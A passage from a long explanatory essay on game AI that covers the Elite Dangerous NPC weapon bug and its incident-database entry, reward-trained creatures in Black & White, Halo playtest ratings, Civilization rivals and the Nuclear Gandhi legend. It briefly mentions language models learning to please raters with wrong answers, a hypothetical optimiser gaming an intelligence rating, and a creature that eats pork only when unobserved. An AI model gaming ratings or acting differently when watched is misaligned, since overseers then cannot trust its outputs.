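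Frontier had let players test the update before release, but they apparently did not report the weapons. One tester wrote in the thread that he had missed the bug "almost certainly" because he had played mostly alone or in Mobius, a private group, and had mostly flown missions instead of looking for fights. He proposed making all testers play in the open mode for part of the test.

This is a player's inference, and only half of it follows from Allen's account. The bug could not appear in solo play, where there is no second machine to take over an NPC, but it could appear in a private group with several members. Another tester in the thread, who had played almost always in the open mode and fought often, did not remember NPCs cheating. A volunteer moderator wondered whether the bug was introduced just before release. Only Frontier would know how many testers used each mode.

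### The repair

Removing the upgrades from NPC ships had already made the hybrids rarer because, as Allen explained, their frequency depended on how many modified weapons were around. The patch that fixed the pointer bug came out on 3 June for computers, with the Xbox version to follow. Brett C's patch notes, *Elite Dangerous*, list the fix as "Fix NPCs ending up with overpowered hybrid weapons". The notes also list changes to the specification, including fewer top-ranked pilots in ordinary traffic. Frontier also refunded the insurance costs of every ship players had lost between the update and the patch. Allen would not promise that he had found the last such bug.

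### One entry in the AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms involving AI, built largely from news stories. Its entry on this case, *Game AI System Produces Imbalanced Game*, describes an AI system that "went rogue and began to create weapons". The entry lists the application as "procedural content generation" and the data inputs as "Videogame play", as if the system had learned from matches. Its ratings of the severity as negligible and the intent as an accident are fair.

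The entry classes the problem as "Specification", which the database defines as behaviour that did not align with the designer's true intentions. The label is correct by that definition, but so it would be for nearly any bug. Anyone searching the database for systems that did what their designers wrote down would therefore also find this case, in which the program departed from what its designers wrote.

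Eleven news reports support the entry, but they are not independent. At least six repeat Antonaci's statement, and two are roundups of AI failures. The eleven also include Massively OP's story, so a reader who followed its link could have corrected the description. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that such databases contain only what someone has published or volunteered, which makes causes hard to classify. In this case the cause was public, but the classification still followed the headlines.

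By then the story had entered the research literature. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) list 16 AI failures since 1959, including "Game NPCs designed unauthorized superweapons", with Kotaku UK as the source. They say they kept only "failures of intended intelligence" and find an exponential trend. They list four failures for 2015 and six for 2016. Without Elite Dangerous, the 2016 count is five and the increase is 25 percent instead of 50. The bug also counts as one failure, the same as a fatal self-driving car crash.

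A single doubtful entry matters much less in today's totals. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) cites 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The larger problem is interpreting such a rise. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes how much people use AI, how often that use does harm, and how often anyone reports the harm. If the press covers 10 percent of incidents one year and 15 percent the next, the count rises by half with no change in harm. Sean McGregor, a co-author of the paper, is also the editor of the Elite Dangerous entry.

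Press attention can raise or lower the count of AI incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that incidents get more coverage when AI is in the news and less once AI becomes routine. A game bug that entered the database because of a Skynet joke is an example of the first effect. It doesn't show that the total is too high, since Mengesha and colleagues think the news-based databases capture only a fraction of all AI harms.

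They propose defining what to count before counting it: who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and over what period. Elite Dangerous would belong in a count of players who lost ships to faulty NPCs, but not in a count of AI systems that devised harmful tools by themselves. The number of players affected would have to be estimated, because the database entry does not give it.

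## Black &amp; White: a creature trained by reward and punishment

Black & White is a strategy game that the British studio Lionhead released in March 2001. The player is the god of an island and gains power as more villagers worship. The player also keeps an animal, such as a cow, an ape or a tiger, which grows very large and can learn to water forests, feed villagers or attack towns. The player teaches this creature by stroking or slapping it with an on-screen hand. Lionhead thus let the player specify much of the creature's behaviour, whereas Bethesda set the instructions for Oblivion's characters before the game's release.

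In his postmortem for Game Developer (2001), studio founder Peter Molyneux writes that Richard Evans, the AI programmer, had to consider what learning is and how practice and reinforcement work before he could build a character that learned like a clever puppy. Molyneux says that the creature's flexibility surprised even Evans, and that the team did not use random elements to make it seem to have a mind of its own. If so, anything odd the creature did came from its design or its history, though the player often could not see the cause.

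### Desires, beliefs and decision trees

Evans wrote design notes for a website about game AI. Wexler (2002), a student at the University of Rochester, used them in *Artificial Intelligence in Games* to explain how the creature works. Evans wanted the creature to be "plausible, malleable, and lovable", but also useful, so it had to learn how to satisfy its master.

The creature's mind combines three kinds of data. A desire, such as hunger, is a perceptron, a simple neural network that multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. In an invented example, a creature has lost half its energy (0.5, weight 0.8) and can see food (1, weight 0.3), so its hunger is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If feedback lowers either weight, the creature eats less readily. Beliefs about individual objects are numbers. In Wexler's example, a fence scores 1.0 as an obstacle to walking, a shallow river 0.5 and a rock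 0.1. Beliefs about general types of object, such as which towns to attack, are decision trees, which sort cases into groups by one feature after another.

The creature acts on a desire by looking up a suitable action in a table. Unlike the soldiers in F.E.A.R., it cannot plan a sequence of steps.

Besides strokes and slaps, the creature learns from the player's commands, from watching the player, villagers and other creatures, and from the results of its own actions. It knows from the start that eating relieves hunger, but not which objects are good to eat. It may bite a fence, find that the fence tastes horrible and leaves it hungry, and update its food tree.

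This may explain why, as Evans has recalled, the creature ate its own dung in front of the mayor of Guildford in 2000, before the game's release. The code wasn't necessarily faulty, because a creature that hasn't yet learned what counts as food has to try eating different things.

### Nine attacks on towns

Wexler reproduces an example from Evans in which the creature has attacked nine towns. Negative scores are slaps and positive scores are strokes.

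| Allegiance | Defence | Tribe | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Weak | Celtic | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Weak | Celtic | +0.4 |
| Friendly | Strong | Norse | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Strong | Norse | −0.2 |
| Friendly | Medium | Greek | −1.0 |
| Enemy | Medium | Greek | +0.2 |
| Enemy | Strong | Greek | −0.4 |
| Enemy | Medium | Aztec | 0.0 |
| Friendly | Weak | Aztec | −1.0 |

The program looks for the feature that best divides the attacks into groups with similar scores. Evans measured the disorder in each group as entropy and based his method on ID3, an algorithm by Ross Quinlan. A rougher measure, the sum of the squared distances between each score and its group's average, picks the same first feature and is easier to check by hand.

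The total for all nine attacks is 2.62. Grouping them by defence reduces it only to 2.48, and grouping them by tribe to 2.52, because those groups still mix hard slaps with much milder feedback. Grouping them by allegiance reduces it to 0.40, because all four attacks on friendly towns scored −1.0 and the five on enemy towns scored between −0.4 and +0.4.

The tree therefore separates friendly towns from enemy towns first, and the creature leaves the friendly ones alone. It then divides enemy towns by defence, so that the creature attacks weak ones and avoids strong ones. It also divides towns of medium strength by tribe, because the player mildly approved of the attack on the Greeks and was neutral about the one on the Aztecs.

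That last division depends on two attacks and a difference of 0.2, which a slightly clumsy stroke could have produced. A commenter in *Talking 'Bout Game AIs*, an April 2001 Slashdot discussion, warned that a very bushy decision tree has probably fitted noise as well as the real pattern.

The strength of the feedback matters too. Allegiance stands out because the player slapped the creature hard for attacking friends. If the game recorded only whether each score was above zero, the standard entropy formula would narrowly favour dividing the towns by tribe, which leaves 0.53 bits of disorder, over dividing them by allegiance, which leaves 0.54.

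### When the player meant something else

Evans's nine towns are varied enough to separate the three features, but a real player's towns may not be. Suppose a player wants the creature to attack only weakly defended towns, so that it doesn't get hurt. It attacks two weak Celtic towns and gets +0.5 each time, then two strong Norse towns and gets −0.5 each time. Dividing these attacks by either defence or tribe leaves no disorder. If the program picks tribe, the creature will attack a Celtic fortress and ignore a defenceless Norse village, even though the player judged all four attacks correctly. Praise for an attack on a weak Norse town would have separated defence from tribe.

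The tree may also have no feature for the player's reason. If the player slapped the creature for trampling crops on the way to a town, the program would still use the town's allegiance, defence and tribe to explain the slap.

A single slap is even more ambiguous. If a player slaps the creature for attacking a friendly, weak, Celtic town, the intended rule could depend on any one of those features, any two, or all three, which makes seven possible rules. Ten features would allow 1,023. In an interview years later, MCV's *About a boy Molyneux on Milo*, Molyneux recalled that one player's creature might like eating crops while another's liked eating people with blonde hair. Such fine distinctions let players teach precise rules, but they also increase the number of rules a slap could mean.

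A creature can learn the wrong rule because the player's feedback fits that rule and the right one equally well, whereas the circling boat in CoastRunners had found a loophole. The player can discover the mistake only when the creature meets a town where the two rules lead to different actions. People who train language models on human approval face the same ambiguity. Raters can also reward the wrong quality altogether. Halo players, for example, rated enemies as smarter because those enemies were harder to kill.

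### Several lessons from one slap

Players worked out much of the creature's behaviour. In *Black&White creature training, or, Watch what he's thinking!*, Wischik collected their findings from discussion boards and thanked Evans among dozens of contributors. The guide is better evidence than a single forum post, but it isn't the studio's documentation, and Wischik labels some of its claims as unconfirmed.

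According to Wischik, feedback changes several beliefs at once. If the player slaps a creature that has just eaten a fish, it learns to pay less attention to hunger and low energy. It also learns to eat fish less, avoid fish that belong to fishermen, stay away from the shore, and think of the player as an unkind god. The game then displays only the dominant lesson, that the creature will eat less when hungry.

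One Slashdot commenter ran into this difficulty after feeding and rewarding a creature that was growling and very hungry. The game announced that the creature would now eat more when tired, and the commenter complained that the designers had prevented players from knowing what they were rewarding. In Wischik's account, the game treats hunger and low energy as separate reasons to eat. A creature that has gone without food may have both, so the reward could have strengthened both, with the message naming the one the player hadn't considered.

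It can also be unclear which act a slap is meant to punish. Another Slashdot commenter had a cow that kept pulling up bushes and either eating them or throwing them at villagers, food or trees. The player slapped it after each incident and concluded that cows were stupid. The player wanted the cow to stop uprooting bushes, but the slaps came after it had thrown or eaten them, so it may have learned separately not to eat bushes and not to throw them at each of the three targets. The story is a forum joke and weak evidence about the program, but it illustrates how a player can punish the last act in a sequence while objecting to the first.

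Wischik lists other lessons that went wrong:

- A player handed the creature good food and rewarded it for eating. It learned to eat whatever the player handed it, and not to find that food for itself.
- A player threw rocks into the sea as a demonstration. The creature carried a rock to the shore and carefully placed it in the water.
- A player punished the creature for defecating in the wrong places but never praised it for using the right ones. It stopped defecating.
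- A player saw the creature eat a farmer, and offered it grain and a reward instead of a slap. It learned to eat both.

Too much praise for generosity and too little for eating and sleeping can kill a creature. A contributor called Matt K left a good gorilla alone for nine hours. It collected fish at the lake, set off to take them to the village stores and starved to death on the way with the fish in its hands. It came back to life in its pen and repeated the trip, dying in the same spot each time, until there was a large pile of food by the lake. Helping the village was a reasonable goal, but it needed a constraint that put survival first.

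Another contributor, Binro, had an ape that liked pork and waited until Binro's attention was elsewhere before sneaking off to eat it. Wischik calls this deceit and blames excessive punishment, but there is a simpler possible explanation. Binro could slap the ape only for meals he saw, and Wischik says that the player's attention affects what the creature decides to do. If the creature could also learn from that attention, "don't eat pork while he is watching" fitted the slaps as well as "don't eat pork". Molyneux gives another reason for caution about calling the behavior deceit. He told MCV that players of his earlier game Populous swore its villagers felt fear and ambition, when a random number determined which way they walked.

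### How players could teach the right lesson

Wischik's main remedy is to vary the situation. To stop a creature eating fish, the player should punish it for eating fish when hungry, punish it for eating fish when full, and praise it for eating something else when hungry. If each slap counts as −1 and each stroke as +1, eating fish totals −2, while eating when hungry totals −1 + 1 = 0. Eating when full totals −1, which most players would be happy with. The method works like a small controlled experiment, but the player has to notice which factors to control.

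The order of lessons also matters. A player who wants the creature to throw enemy villagers, but not friendly ones, must first let it throw things in general. If the player punishes the first throw, the creature may give up throwing and never get the examples it needs to learn whom to throw.

Wischik reports that too much feedback spoils the creature. If the player judges every action, the creature stands about waiting for approval after each one. Giving full praise for everything doesn't help either, because the creature then can't tell a good action from a better one.

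Lionhead gave players some ways to see what they were teaching. Besides the messages, the creature announced a desire and pointed at the object that interested it. If it wanted to play and pointed at a villager, the player could slap it before anyone got hurt, and the slap would clearly be for that choice. A light bulb above its head showed when it was learning a spell, and a cave held records of its habits.

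But the message "your creature will now eat more of this" didn't identify the food. Wischik thinks the designers did this to make players watch their creatures. A player who missed the meal could pause the game, go to the cave and check whether the number of humans eaten had gone up.

Feedback could change when a creature acted and on what, but could not give it an action outside the table of actions. Molyneux claims in Game Developer that players could teach the creature anything they could do themselves. This is compatible with the table's limits, because the game also limited what players could do. He says the team kept the creature's complexity to a minimum so that it would run fast.

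The team also restricted which animals could be creatures. Molyneux had wanted to let players raise any living thing, including a human villager. But players would have expected a human to learn faster than a turtle, and disciplining one would have meant slapping a man, woman or child. Lionhead dropped humans, along with ants, fish and butterflies.

In the 2001 postmortem, Molyneux called the creature's AI "absolutely spot-on". About four years later, he named the creature learning system as one of the flawed parts of the first game in GameSpot's *Black & White 2 Updated Q&A*. He said players of the sequel would be able to see the creature's thoughts, teach it a specific lesson easily, and change their minds about what they had taught it. He was promoting an unfinished game, so his remarks are better evidence of what Lionhead thought had gone wrong than of how well the changes worked. Teaching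 a specific lesson addresses the ambiguity of a slap, because the creature no longer has to infer what the player meant.

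## Halo: enemies that players rated smarter because they were harder to kill

Halo: Combat Evolved is a science-fiction shooter that Bungie released for Microsoft's original Xbox in November 2001. The player fights the Covenant, an alliance of alien species in which small, cowardly Grunts follow large, aggressive Elites. Bungie wrote the enemies' behaviour by hand, so the enemies did not learn from the player as the creature in Black & White did. The studio relied on playtests to find out how players perceived them.

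Two of the developers, the programmer Chris Butcher and the designer Jaime Griesemer, described this work in their 2002 Game Developers Conference talk, *The Illusion of Intelligence*. A Halo fan site keeps their speaker notes under the heading *They're Random, Baby!*. Griesemer began by pointing out that the title promised only the illusion of intelligence. The pair had tips for making enemies appear intelligent but none for making them intelligent, because "we don't know how to do that, but it sounds really hard".

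### Two playtests and their numbers

According to the speaker notes, Bungie brought in 25 to 35 people for each playtest who were not dedicated gamers and had never played Halo. The designers watched them play in a lab for an hour, and the testers then filled out a survey while the experience was fresh. In one early session, more than half of the testers asked if they could stop and go home.

Designers need outsiders for this because they can't easily judge their own work. A Halo 3 mission designer told Game Developer that it is hard to see how difficult a mission is when "you already know the clever things to do".

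Butcher and Griesemer gave results from one test with weak enemies and one with tough enemies:

| Survey answer | Weak enemies | Tough enemies |
|---|---|---|
| Too hard | 12% | 7% |
| About right | 52% | 92% |
| Too easy | 36% | 0% |
| Very intelligent | 8% | 43% |
| Somewhat intelligent | 72% | 57% |
| Not intelligent | 20% | 0% |

The slide gives no sample sizes or significance test, but the weak-enemy percentages fit exactly 25 answers and the tough-enemy percentages fit about 28. If those counts are right, two people called the weak enemies very intelligent and twelve said the same of the tough ones. By Fisher's exact test, if the two groups held the same opinion, a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about once in 200 tries. Chance is therefore not the most likely explanation, even though the samples are small.

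The cause of the difference is less clear. Butcher and Griesemer put the figures under the word "Lifespan", followed by "Smarter = Tougher" and "Tougher = Smarter", but did not list what they had changed. The tough enemies presumably took longer to kill. They may also have done more damage, or the second test may have used a later version of the game with other improvements.

Bungie changed more than the enemies' toughness during development. According to *The Levin Analysis and Subsequent Bungie Statements*, Griesemer confirmed on a fan forum in March 2001 that the team had made the AI a bit dumber, and joked that it "kept kicking Joe's ass". The slides give no dates for the two playtests, so either could have come before or after that change.

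Fewer testers found the game too hard when the enemies were tougher, which is not what one would expect if nothing else had changed. The drop was only from three people to two, so it probably means nothing. The rise in testers who rated the difficulty "about right", from 52 to 92 percent, matters more. Testers who are enjoying a game may rate everything about it more generously, so the intelligence rating may have partly measured how much they liked the fights.

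A better test would have randomly assigned people to two versions of the game that differed only in the enemies' health, but Bungie was trying to finish the game and had no particular reason to run one. The result has become a teaching example. Sturtevant's university lecture slides, *Video Game AI*, reproduce the figures under the line "Stronger enemies perceived as smarter", which fairly summarizes the pattern but leaves out the doubts about its cause.

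### Why toughness might look like intelligence

Perhaps players rated tougher enemies smarter because those enemies lived long enough to show what they could do. Halo's Elites seek cover when they are hurt, but players see this only if the Elite survives long enough to run. As a made-up example, suppose the player's gun removes 50 points of health a second and an Elite runs for cover once it has lost half its health. An Elite that starts with 50 points has half a second left to run. One that starts with 200 has two seconds, and may reach a rock, recover and come back. Both follow the same rule, but the weaker one looks as if it never tried to escape.

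An article on Game Developer favours the explanation that Halo's enemies seemed smarter because they survived longer. It says the biggest difference between enemies on the easiest and hardest settings is that those on the hardest have more health, so they live long enough to do more "cool clever things". They are also more accurate and do more damage. PopMatters reports, second-hand, that playtesters were more complimentary when they could watch the AI perform various tasks than when they killed it on sight.

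Alternatively, players may take difficulty in winning as evidence of a clever opponent. The speaker notes include the remark "Easy enemies are assumed to be dumb", which suggests this explanation. Something similar happened with a pool game whose AI could pot a ball from anywhere but never calculated where the white ball would go next. According to Isegoria's *The AI's Too Good*, people complained that it was too good. A human who potted ball after ball would have to plan each position in advance, so players assumed that the computer was planning too.

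If the first explanation is right, players who fought the tougher enemies gave the better-informed rating because they had seen more of the AI, while under the second, they mistook toughness for intelligence. Either way, Bungie could raise the rating without improving the enemies' decisions. A third playtest, with enemies that had plenty of health but few tactics, could have separated the two explanations. If testers had still called those enemies very intelligent, they would have been rating the health.

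Besides adjusting enemies' health, Halo's designers used level layout and combat distance to make them seem smarter. According to the speaker notes, the AI has nothing intelligent to do in a corridor, but enemies can flank the player in a space with several routes. Too many routes made a fight chaotic, so the designers added an open killing zone between two positions with good cover. They also adjusted weapon ranges and the distances at which enemies became active, because the AI looked oblivious when players sniped it and robotic when they fought it at very close range.

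### The pause that looked like a fault

Early versions of Halo's enemies paused briefly between seeing the player and recognising them as an enemy. The designers added this pause so that players could shoot first, or retreat from a fight they couldn't handle.

Testers thought the behavior was a bug and said it made the AI look dumb, so Bungie removed it from every character. The program had followed its specification and the behavior had a good purpose, but players could see only an alien staring at them and doing nothing. Bethesda later had the same worry about letting Oblivion's characters steal from the player.

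Removing the pause made the enemies look smarter but took the extra moment away from the player. That loss could matter a lot with some enemies. In Halo 2, players hated the snipers among the Jackals, another Covenant species. Halo 3 gave these snipers the pause back and made them far more enjoyable, according to *Teaming Up with Halo's AI* (Wu, 2007), a note on the same fan site. This is one fan's judgement, but there is a plausible reason the pause would suit snipers better. Hesitating makes a nearby enemy look stupid, but a player can hardly see a distant sniper hesitate and still gets the extra time to find cover.

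So the testers' comments were good evidence of how the pause looked, but not of whether players needed it. Surveying players about whether enemies seem intelligent will not reveal that a stupid-looking delay also keeps the fight fair.

### Grunts that fled and nobody noticed

When an Elite dies in Halo, the Grunts nearby run away. At first no tester noticed, so Bungie kept adding clues. In the finished game every Grunt runs every time, screaming and waving its hands above its head, and about half the time one of them also shouts "Leader Dead, Run Away!" The speakers still guessed that fewer than a third of players connected the Grunts' retreat to the Elite's death, but they did not describe a survey question behind that figure.

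The decision itself is simple. Damian Isla, who worked on the AI of the next two games, describes the version in Halo 2 in *GDC 2005 Proceeding* (2005). It works roughly like this:

1. A character dies, and the game notifies the others.
2. The program checks whether the dead character was a leader and whether other leaders are nearby.
3. If the conditions hold, it adds the option of fleeing to a Grunt's list of possible behaviours for a second or two.
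4. The Grunt flees unless something higher on the list applies, such as climbing into the player's vehicle.

A player sees none of these steps. To learn that Grunts flee when their leader dies, the player has to notice both the death and the flight in the middle of a gunfight, when an alien might run for many other reasons, including the player's own shooting. Every exception makes the rule harder to learn, because a Grunt that stays put after its leader dies looks like evidence against it.

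Isla later told Hyper magazine, as Game Developer reported, that subtlety "flies straight over the player's head" and that anyone who wants to portray a social hierarchy during a gun battle has to "crank it to 11". Grunts also showed the hierarchy by positioning themselves in front of the more valuable Elites, but he thought the panicked run showed it most clearly.

Bungie wanted its characters to be legible, so that a player could tell what they were doing and why. Isla calls this transparency, and says an untrained observer should be able to guess a character's internal state and explain and predict its actions. Butcher and Griesemer list randomness, hidden states and a "fuzzy" emotion system among the ideas Halo's developers discarded for the sake of legibility. An enemy with a concealed mood might behave more subtly, but according to the speaker notes, a decision players don't understand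 seems much less smart and is harder to learn from.

The team used simple causes and effects instead of hidden moods, and gave each species a caricature of a personality. Grunts are cowards, so they hide when the player aims at them. Elites rarely hide unless the player does, and charge when badly hurt. Characters showed what they were about to do through posture, gesture and speech. The game's 5,147 recorded lines of combat dialogue are labeled "flavor only" in the slides, meaning that the lines reflected the characters' decisions but did not influence them.

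Players can easily be wrong about whether a game chose its characters' actions or their dialogue first. Sturtevant quotes a case from F.E.A.R. in which a player was impressed that soldiers obeyed one another's spoken orders. The program had chosen the squad's actions first and picked the words afterwards.

Most of Halo's players apparently missed a real connection between an Elite's death and the Grunts' panic, while the F.E.A.R. player saw one that did not exist. A studio therefore has to ask players what they believe, because it cannot work this out from the program alone.

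### When the gap becomes a failure

Bungie cared mainly about whether the enemies seemed intelligent to players, so giving them more health was a legitimate way to raise their intelligence rating. It was not specification gaming, because it did not defeat the purpose of the goal. The rating would have been a proxy, or measurable stand-in, if Bungie had instead cared about the quality of the enemies' decisions.

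Even so, an hour of play by newcomers is a limited measure of that impression, because people who play for a hundred hours have far more chances to see through a trick, as some Warcraft players did with attackers that appeared from nowhere.

The false belief causes a problem when a player acts on it. The speaker notes give an example, though they don't treat it as a problem. Players assume that enemies near a power switch know they are supposed to protect it, "until you prove that they are just standing around". Bungie mostly faked such strategic goals, which works for a player who charges in. But another player might attack the switch from one side to draw the guards away from the other. If the guards aren't programmed to protect the switch, they won't respond to the diversion, and a sensible plan fails because the game encouraged a wrong idea of its enemies. The Grunts' panic doesn't have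 this drawback, since a player who works out the rule can use it by shooting the Elite first.

A studio can mislead itself similarly. Suppose a programmer improves how enemies choose cover, and in the same week a designer halves their health. The next group of testers rates the enemies less intelligent, and the team throws out the better code. To judge the code by these ratings, the team would have to keep the enemies' toughness constant between tests. The Halo slides do not show that Bungie did this.

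Giving an optimiser the rating as its goal would be even riskier. A program told to maximise the share of testers who answer "very intelligent" could change the enemies' tactics, but raising their health would be much easier. It would probably do that first, and might keep raising it after the fights had become tedious. The survey's other question offers some protection, because testers could answer that the game was too hard. Bungie's designers also watched people play, so they could see without a survey when players had lost interest.

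The extra health served Bungie well, but the same change would count as specification gaming if the program's owners had wanted an enemy that made better decisions. The stakes are higher when people depend on the decisions themselves, as they do with language models, some of which have learned to please their raters with wrong answers.

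## Civilization, S.T.A.L.K.E.R. and StarCraft II: opponents that play too well

Most enemies in Halo live for a few seconds, but a computer-run rival in a strategy game may last for hours and can win the game. In Civilization, a series Sid Meier began in 1991, the player leads a nation from its first settlement to the space age, usually against rival nations that the computer controls. Soren Johnson programmed those rivals for Civilization III and was the lead designer of Civilization IV. In February 2008 he gave a talk about these rivals, titled "Playing to Lose", at the Game Developers Conference.

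When he announced the talk on his blog, Johnson (2008) distinguished "good" AI, which is the player's opponent and tries to win, from "fun" AI, which is an extension of the game's design and should give the player an enjoyable game even if it loses. A chess program built for champions is a good AI in this sense, while the AI in Warcraft, whose attackers stopped when the player had almost lost, was a fun one.

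Civilization falls between these extremes, according to Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose*, a summary that Johnson later posted with a reconstruction of the talk. Its AI rivals can found cities, do research and win, much as the player can, so people expect them to compete. People also expect them to behave decently, which an AI that plays only to win has no reason to do.

### Betrayal by a computer

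Johnson explained the difficulty in Designer Notes' *Donkeyspace AI Interview*, a conversation with game designer Frank Lantz. A two-sided game needs no diplomacy, because the AI can rate a move by adding what it gains to what its opponent loses. With three or more sides, the AI must also choose whom to hurt, and players take that choice personally.

Suppose the player is ten turns from victory, and a computer-run ally has a 2 percent chance of winning if it stays loyal and a 10 percent chance if it invades. An AI built only to maximize its chance of winning will invade, even after 3,000 years of peace in game time. The player sees a friend attack for no apparent reason. The code works as written, but the objective is wrong because winning is only a proxy for being a good rival.

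Johnson says that players call such an AI "crazy" but accept the same move from another person because they can imagine making it themselves. They also expect computer-run nations not to gang up on whoever is about to win. Civilization's computer-run rivals therefore avoided sudden betrayals and did not rush to destroy the player's first, poorly defended city. They also built fewer cities than the rules allowed, although packing in more would have made them stronger.

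Johnson gave the rivals attitudes in place of a pure calculation of advantage. Since Civilization III, each rival has had one of a few attitudes toward the player, from "friendly" through "cautious" to "furious". The attitude changes how the rival plays, and its causes are visible and make intuitive sense. A player who has offended a neighbour can therefore see an attack coming and try to prevent it.

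Restraint may even make an opponent seem more human. A reader commenting on Johnson's summary recalled an example from the talk, in which one side accepts a technology in exchange for peace and invades on the next turn. Human players do this to each other, but Johnson would not let the AI do it. The reader guessed that players who didn't know which nations humans controlled would assume the treacherous ones were run by the AI.

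A failed experiment in another game gives that guess some support. *AI and Designers Discussion* contains messages that Johnson exchanged with several developers before a conference panel. One of them, Josh Mosqueira, had worked on the war game Company of Heroes. He wrote that his team tried to make its AI more efficient and ruthless as a match went on, but this made it too obvious that the opponent was a program, because even professional players did not play that way. This is a first-hand anecdote without test results, but it suggests that ruthlessness can spoil the illusion of a human rival as well as the player's mood.

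How much players mind a strong AI opponent also depends on the game. Johnson later made Offworld Trading Company, in which rival businesses compete mostly through prices and investments. Its AI could calculate returns faster than a person and compete hard without causing the same resentment. Driving up the price of water can ruin a competitor, but Johnson says it doesn't feel as mean as conquering cities "you founded and named after your kids".

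### Players who want a real contest

Some players prefer a rival that tries to win. In *Soren Johnson's Blog*, a thread on the forum CivFanatics, one of them complains in detail about Civilization IV. Johnson had argued in the 2008 announcement that Civilization could never have a "fair" difficulty level, at which the AI plays the same game as the human. Instead, the AI gets larger bonuses at higher levels. According to the poster, those bonuses combined badly with the leaders' personalities, because some leaders tried to win and others hardly tried.

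In the poster's example, seven nations share the world. On a distant continent, one strong leader has peaceful neighbours and already holds 20 percent of the world's land. It conquers some neighbours and takes others as vassals, raising its share to more than 40 percent. The player has an aggressive neighbour, fights hard for every city and ends up with 14 percent at best. In another game at the same difficulty, with weak rivals everywhere, the same player wins easily. The poster concluded that where the leaders were placed could decide the game "at turn 0".

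The poster also described games in which another forum member hid the human nation in a remote place and let the AI nations play until one won. The poster reported guessing the winner correctly each time. There were only a few such games, and the poster gave no exact count, so the guesses are limited evidence that personality matters more than events during the game.

Others in the thread disagreed. One called the remark about turn 0 an exaggeration and liked unequal rivals because they gave each leader character. This player preferred very long games with at least 30 nations, where several strong rivals usually survive. Another said luck had kept them playing for years. The complaint applies mainly to the top difficulty levels, where the bonuses are largest and a skilled player has the least room to recover from a bad start.

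Johnson accepted part of the objection. *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (Johnson, 2010) describes a pattern that the critic Tom Chick noticed in his own playing. Chick enjoys a strategy game more and more as he learns it, then loses interest when he finds that the AI can't play it. In Empire: Total War, for instance, the AI could not coordinate ships and soldiers well enough to invade by sea, so players who knew this could leave their coasts undefended.

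Johnson argues in the column that designers should leave out or simplify features the AI cannot handle. He praises Rise of Nations, in which soldiers who reach the shore turn into boats. The AI does not have to gather transports and escorts, so it can attack across water, and many players were glad to be rid of the same chore.

The 2008 talk and the 2010 column are compatible because an AI can be competent without being ruthless. It can be able to invade by sea, for example, and still not attack its friends. In the exchange with other developers, Johnson asked for an AI that could use every option in a symmetrical game, since a player has no reason to build ships that detect submarines if the AI never builds submarines. He still did not want it to betray the player whenever that gave it an advantage.

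Johnson's later game Old World offers ruthless opponents as an option called Competitive AI. When it is on, rivals start to dislike the player for winning, attack a player who expands too quickly and combine against the leader near the end. His interview with Lantz presents this as a setting for people who understand what such an opponent will do. It is a good option for players who want a contest, because nobody who has chosen it can call a betrayal a malfunction. Luck still determines who starts next to whom.

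### Nuclear Gandhi

The most famous story about a Civilization rival concerns Gandhi, who leads India in the original 1991 game. According to the story, each leader had an aggression score from 1 to 10, and Gandhi's was 1. Adopting democracy lowered the score by 2, which took Gandhi's to −1. The program supposedly stored the score in a single byte that could hold only whole numbers from 0 to 255, so −1 wrapped round to 255, and India then attacked everyone with nuclear missiles.

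Meier denied the story in his 2020 memoir. Gaming Retro quotes him as writing, "The overflow error never happened at all." If the story were true, this would be an implementation bug, like the hybrid weapons in Elite Dangerous.

His own explanation, quoted by Kotaku, is that Gandhi used nuclear weapons in wartime as every other leader did. Gandhi also threatened the player often, because one of his main traits was avoiding war and deterrence was an effective way to do that. All the leaders used the same script, including the line about words "backed by nuclear weapons". India favoured science, so it often had such weapons early. Players remembered Gandhi's threats because they were startling coming from him, though they seemed normal from other leaders.

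Meier was less definite in *Ep. 8* of the Video Game History Foundation's podcast, which was about the memoir. He had not recovered the source code from his old computer, so his denial rests on memory. He enjoys the legend, and said he almost preferred to leave the matter a mystery. When a host asked whether the bug could be real after all, he began to answer that anything was possible.

The game's data gives a better reason to reject the story. In the DOS version's program file, a leader's aggression has only three values: −1 for friendly, 0 for neutral and 1 for aggressive. The file stores each in two bytes, and −1 is an ordinary setting. Brian Reynolds, the lead designer of Civilization II, also remembered three levels and said that a third of the leaders shared Gandhi's. A bug that affected peaceful leaders when they adopted democracy should have made all of them warlike, yet the legend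 is only about Gandhi. The arithmetic in the story is wrong, although the data table can't rule out every possible bug because it doesn't show how the rest of the program uses the numbers.

The story is also much younger than the game. A user added it to the website TV Tropes in 2012, without evidence, and it spread widely in 2014. By then, Civilization V (2010) did have a nuclear Gandhi. Its designer, Jon Shafer, had set Gandhi's preferences for building and using nuclear weapons to 12 as a joke, while most leaders had values between 4 and 6. The game shifts each value by up to 2 at the start, so Gandhi's never fell below 10. Shafer intended this behaviour, and it may have helped people believe they remembered it from the first game.

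People who worked on the series disagree about even simpler facts. Johnson wrote in his 2010 column that Meier had not allowed the AI in the original game to use nuclear weapons, which contradicts the memoir. Meier is the better witness, since he made that game and Johnson joined the series later.

### A-Life in S.T.A.L.K.E.R.

S.T.A.L.K.E.R.: Shadow of Chernobyl is a shooter that the Ukrainian studio GSC Game World released in 2007. The player is one of many treasure hunters, called stalkers, who explore the Zone, a contaminated region around the Chernobyl power station. The developers wanted the other stalkers to lead lives of their own, so they built a simulation called A-Life that moved them around the Zone even when the player was elsewhere.

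Champandard and Kumar (2008) interviewed Dmitriy Iassenev, the programmer behind A-Life, about the system. Characters within a set distance of the player, usually about 150 metres, are "online", with full animation, detailed paths and complete combat behaviour. All other characters are "offline" and move along a coarse map of connected points. The program switches characters between modes as the player moves.

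In early versions, an offline character's day might go like this:

1. A dealer gives him a quest to find an artifact, a valuable object produced by the Zone.
2. He travels to the area where it should be. On the way he meets an enemy, and the program resolves the fight in turns, using a formula and some chance. Either of them may die, run away or fail to notice the other.
3. If he meets a friendly or neutral stalker, the two trade.
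4. If he finds the artifact, he takes it back to the dealer, sells it and picks another quest.

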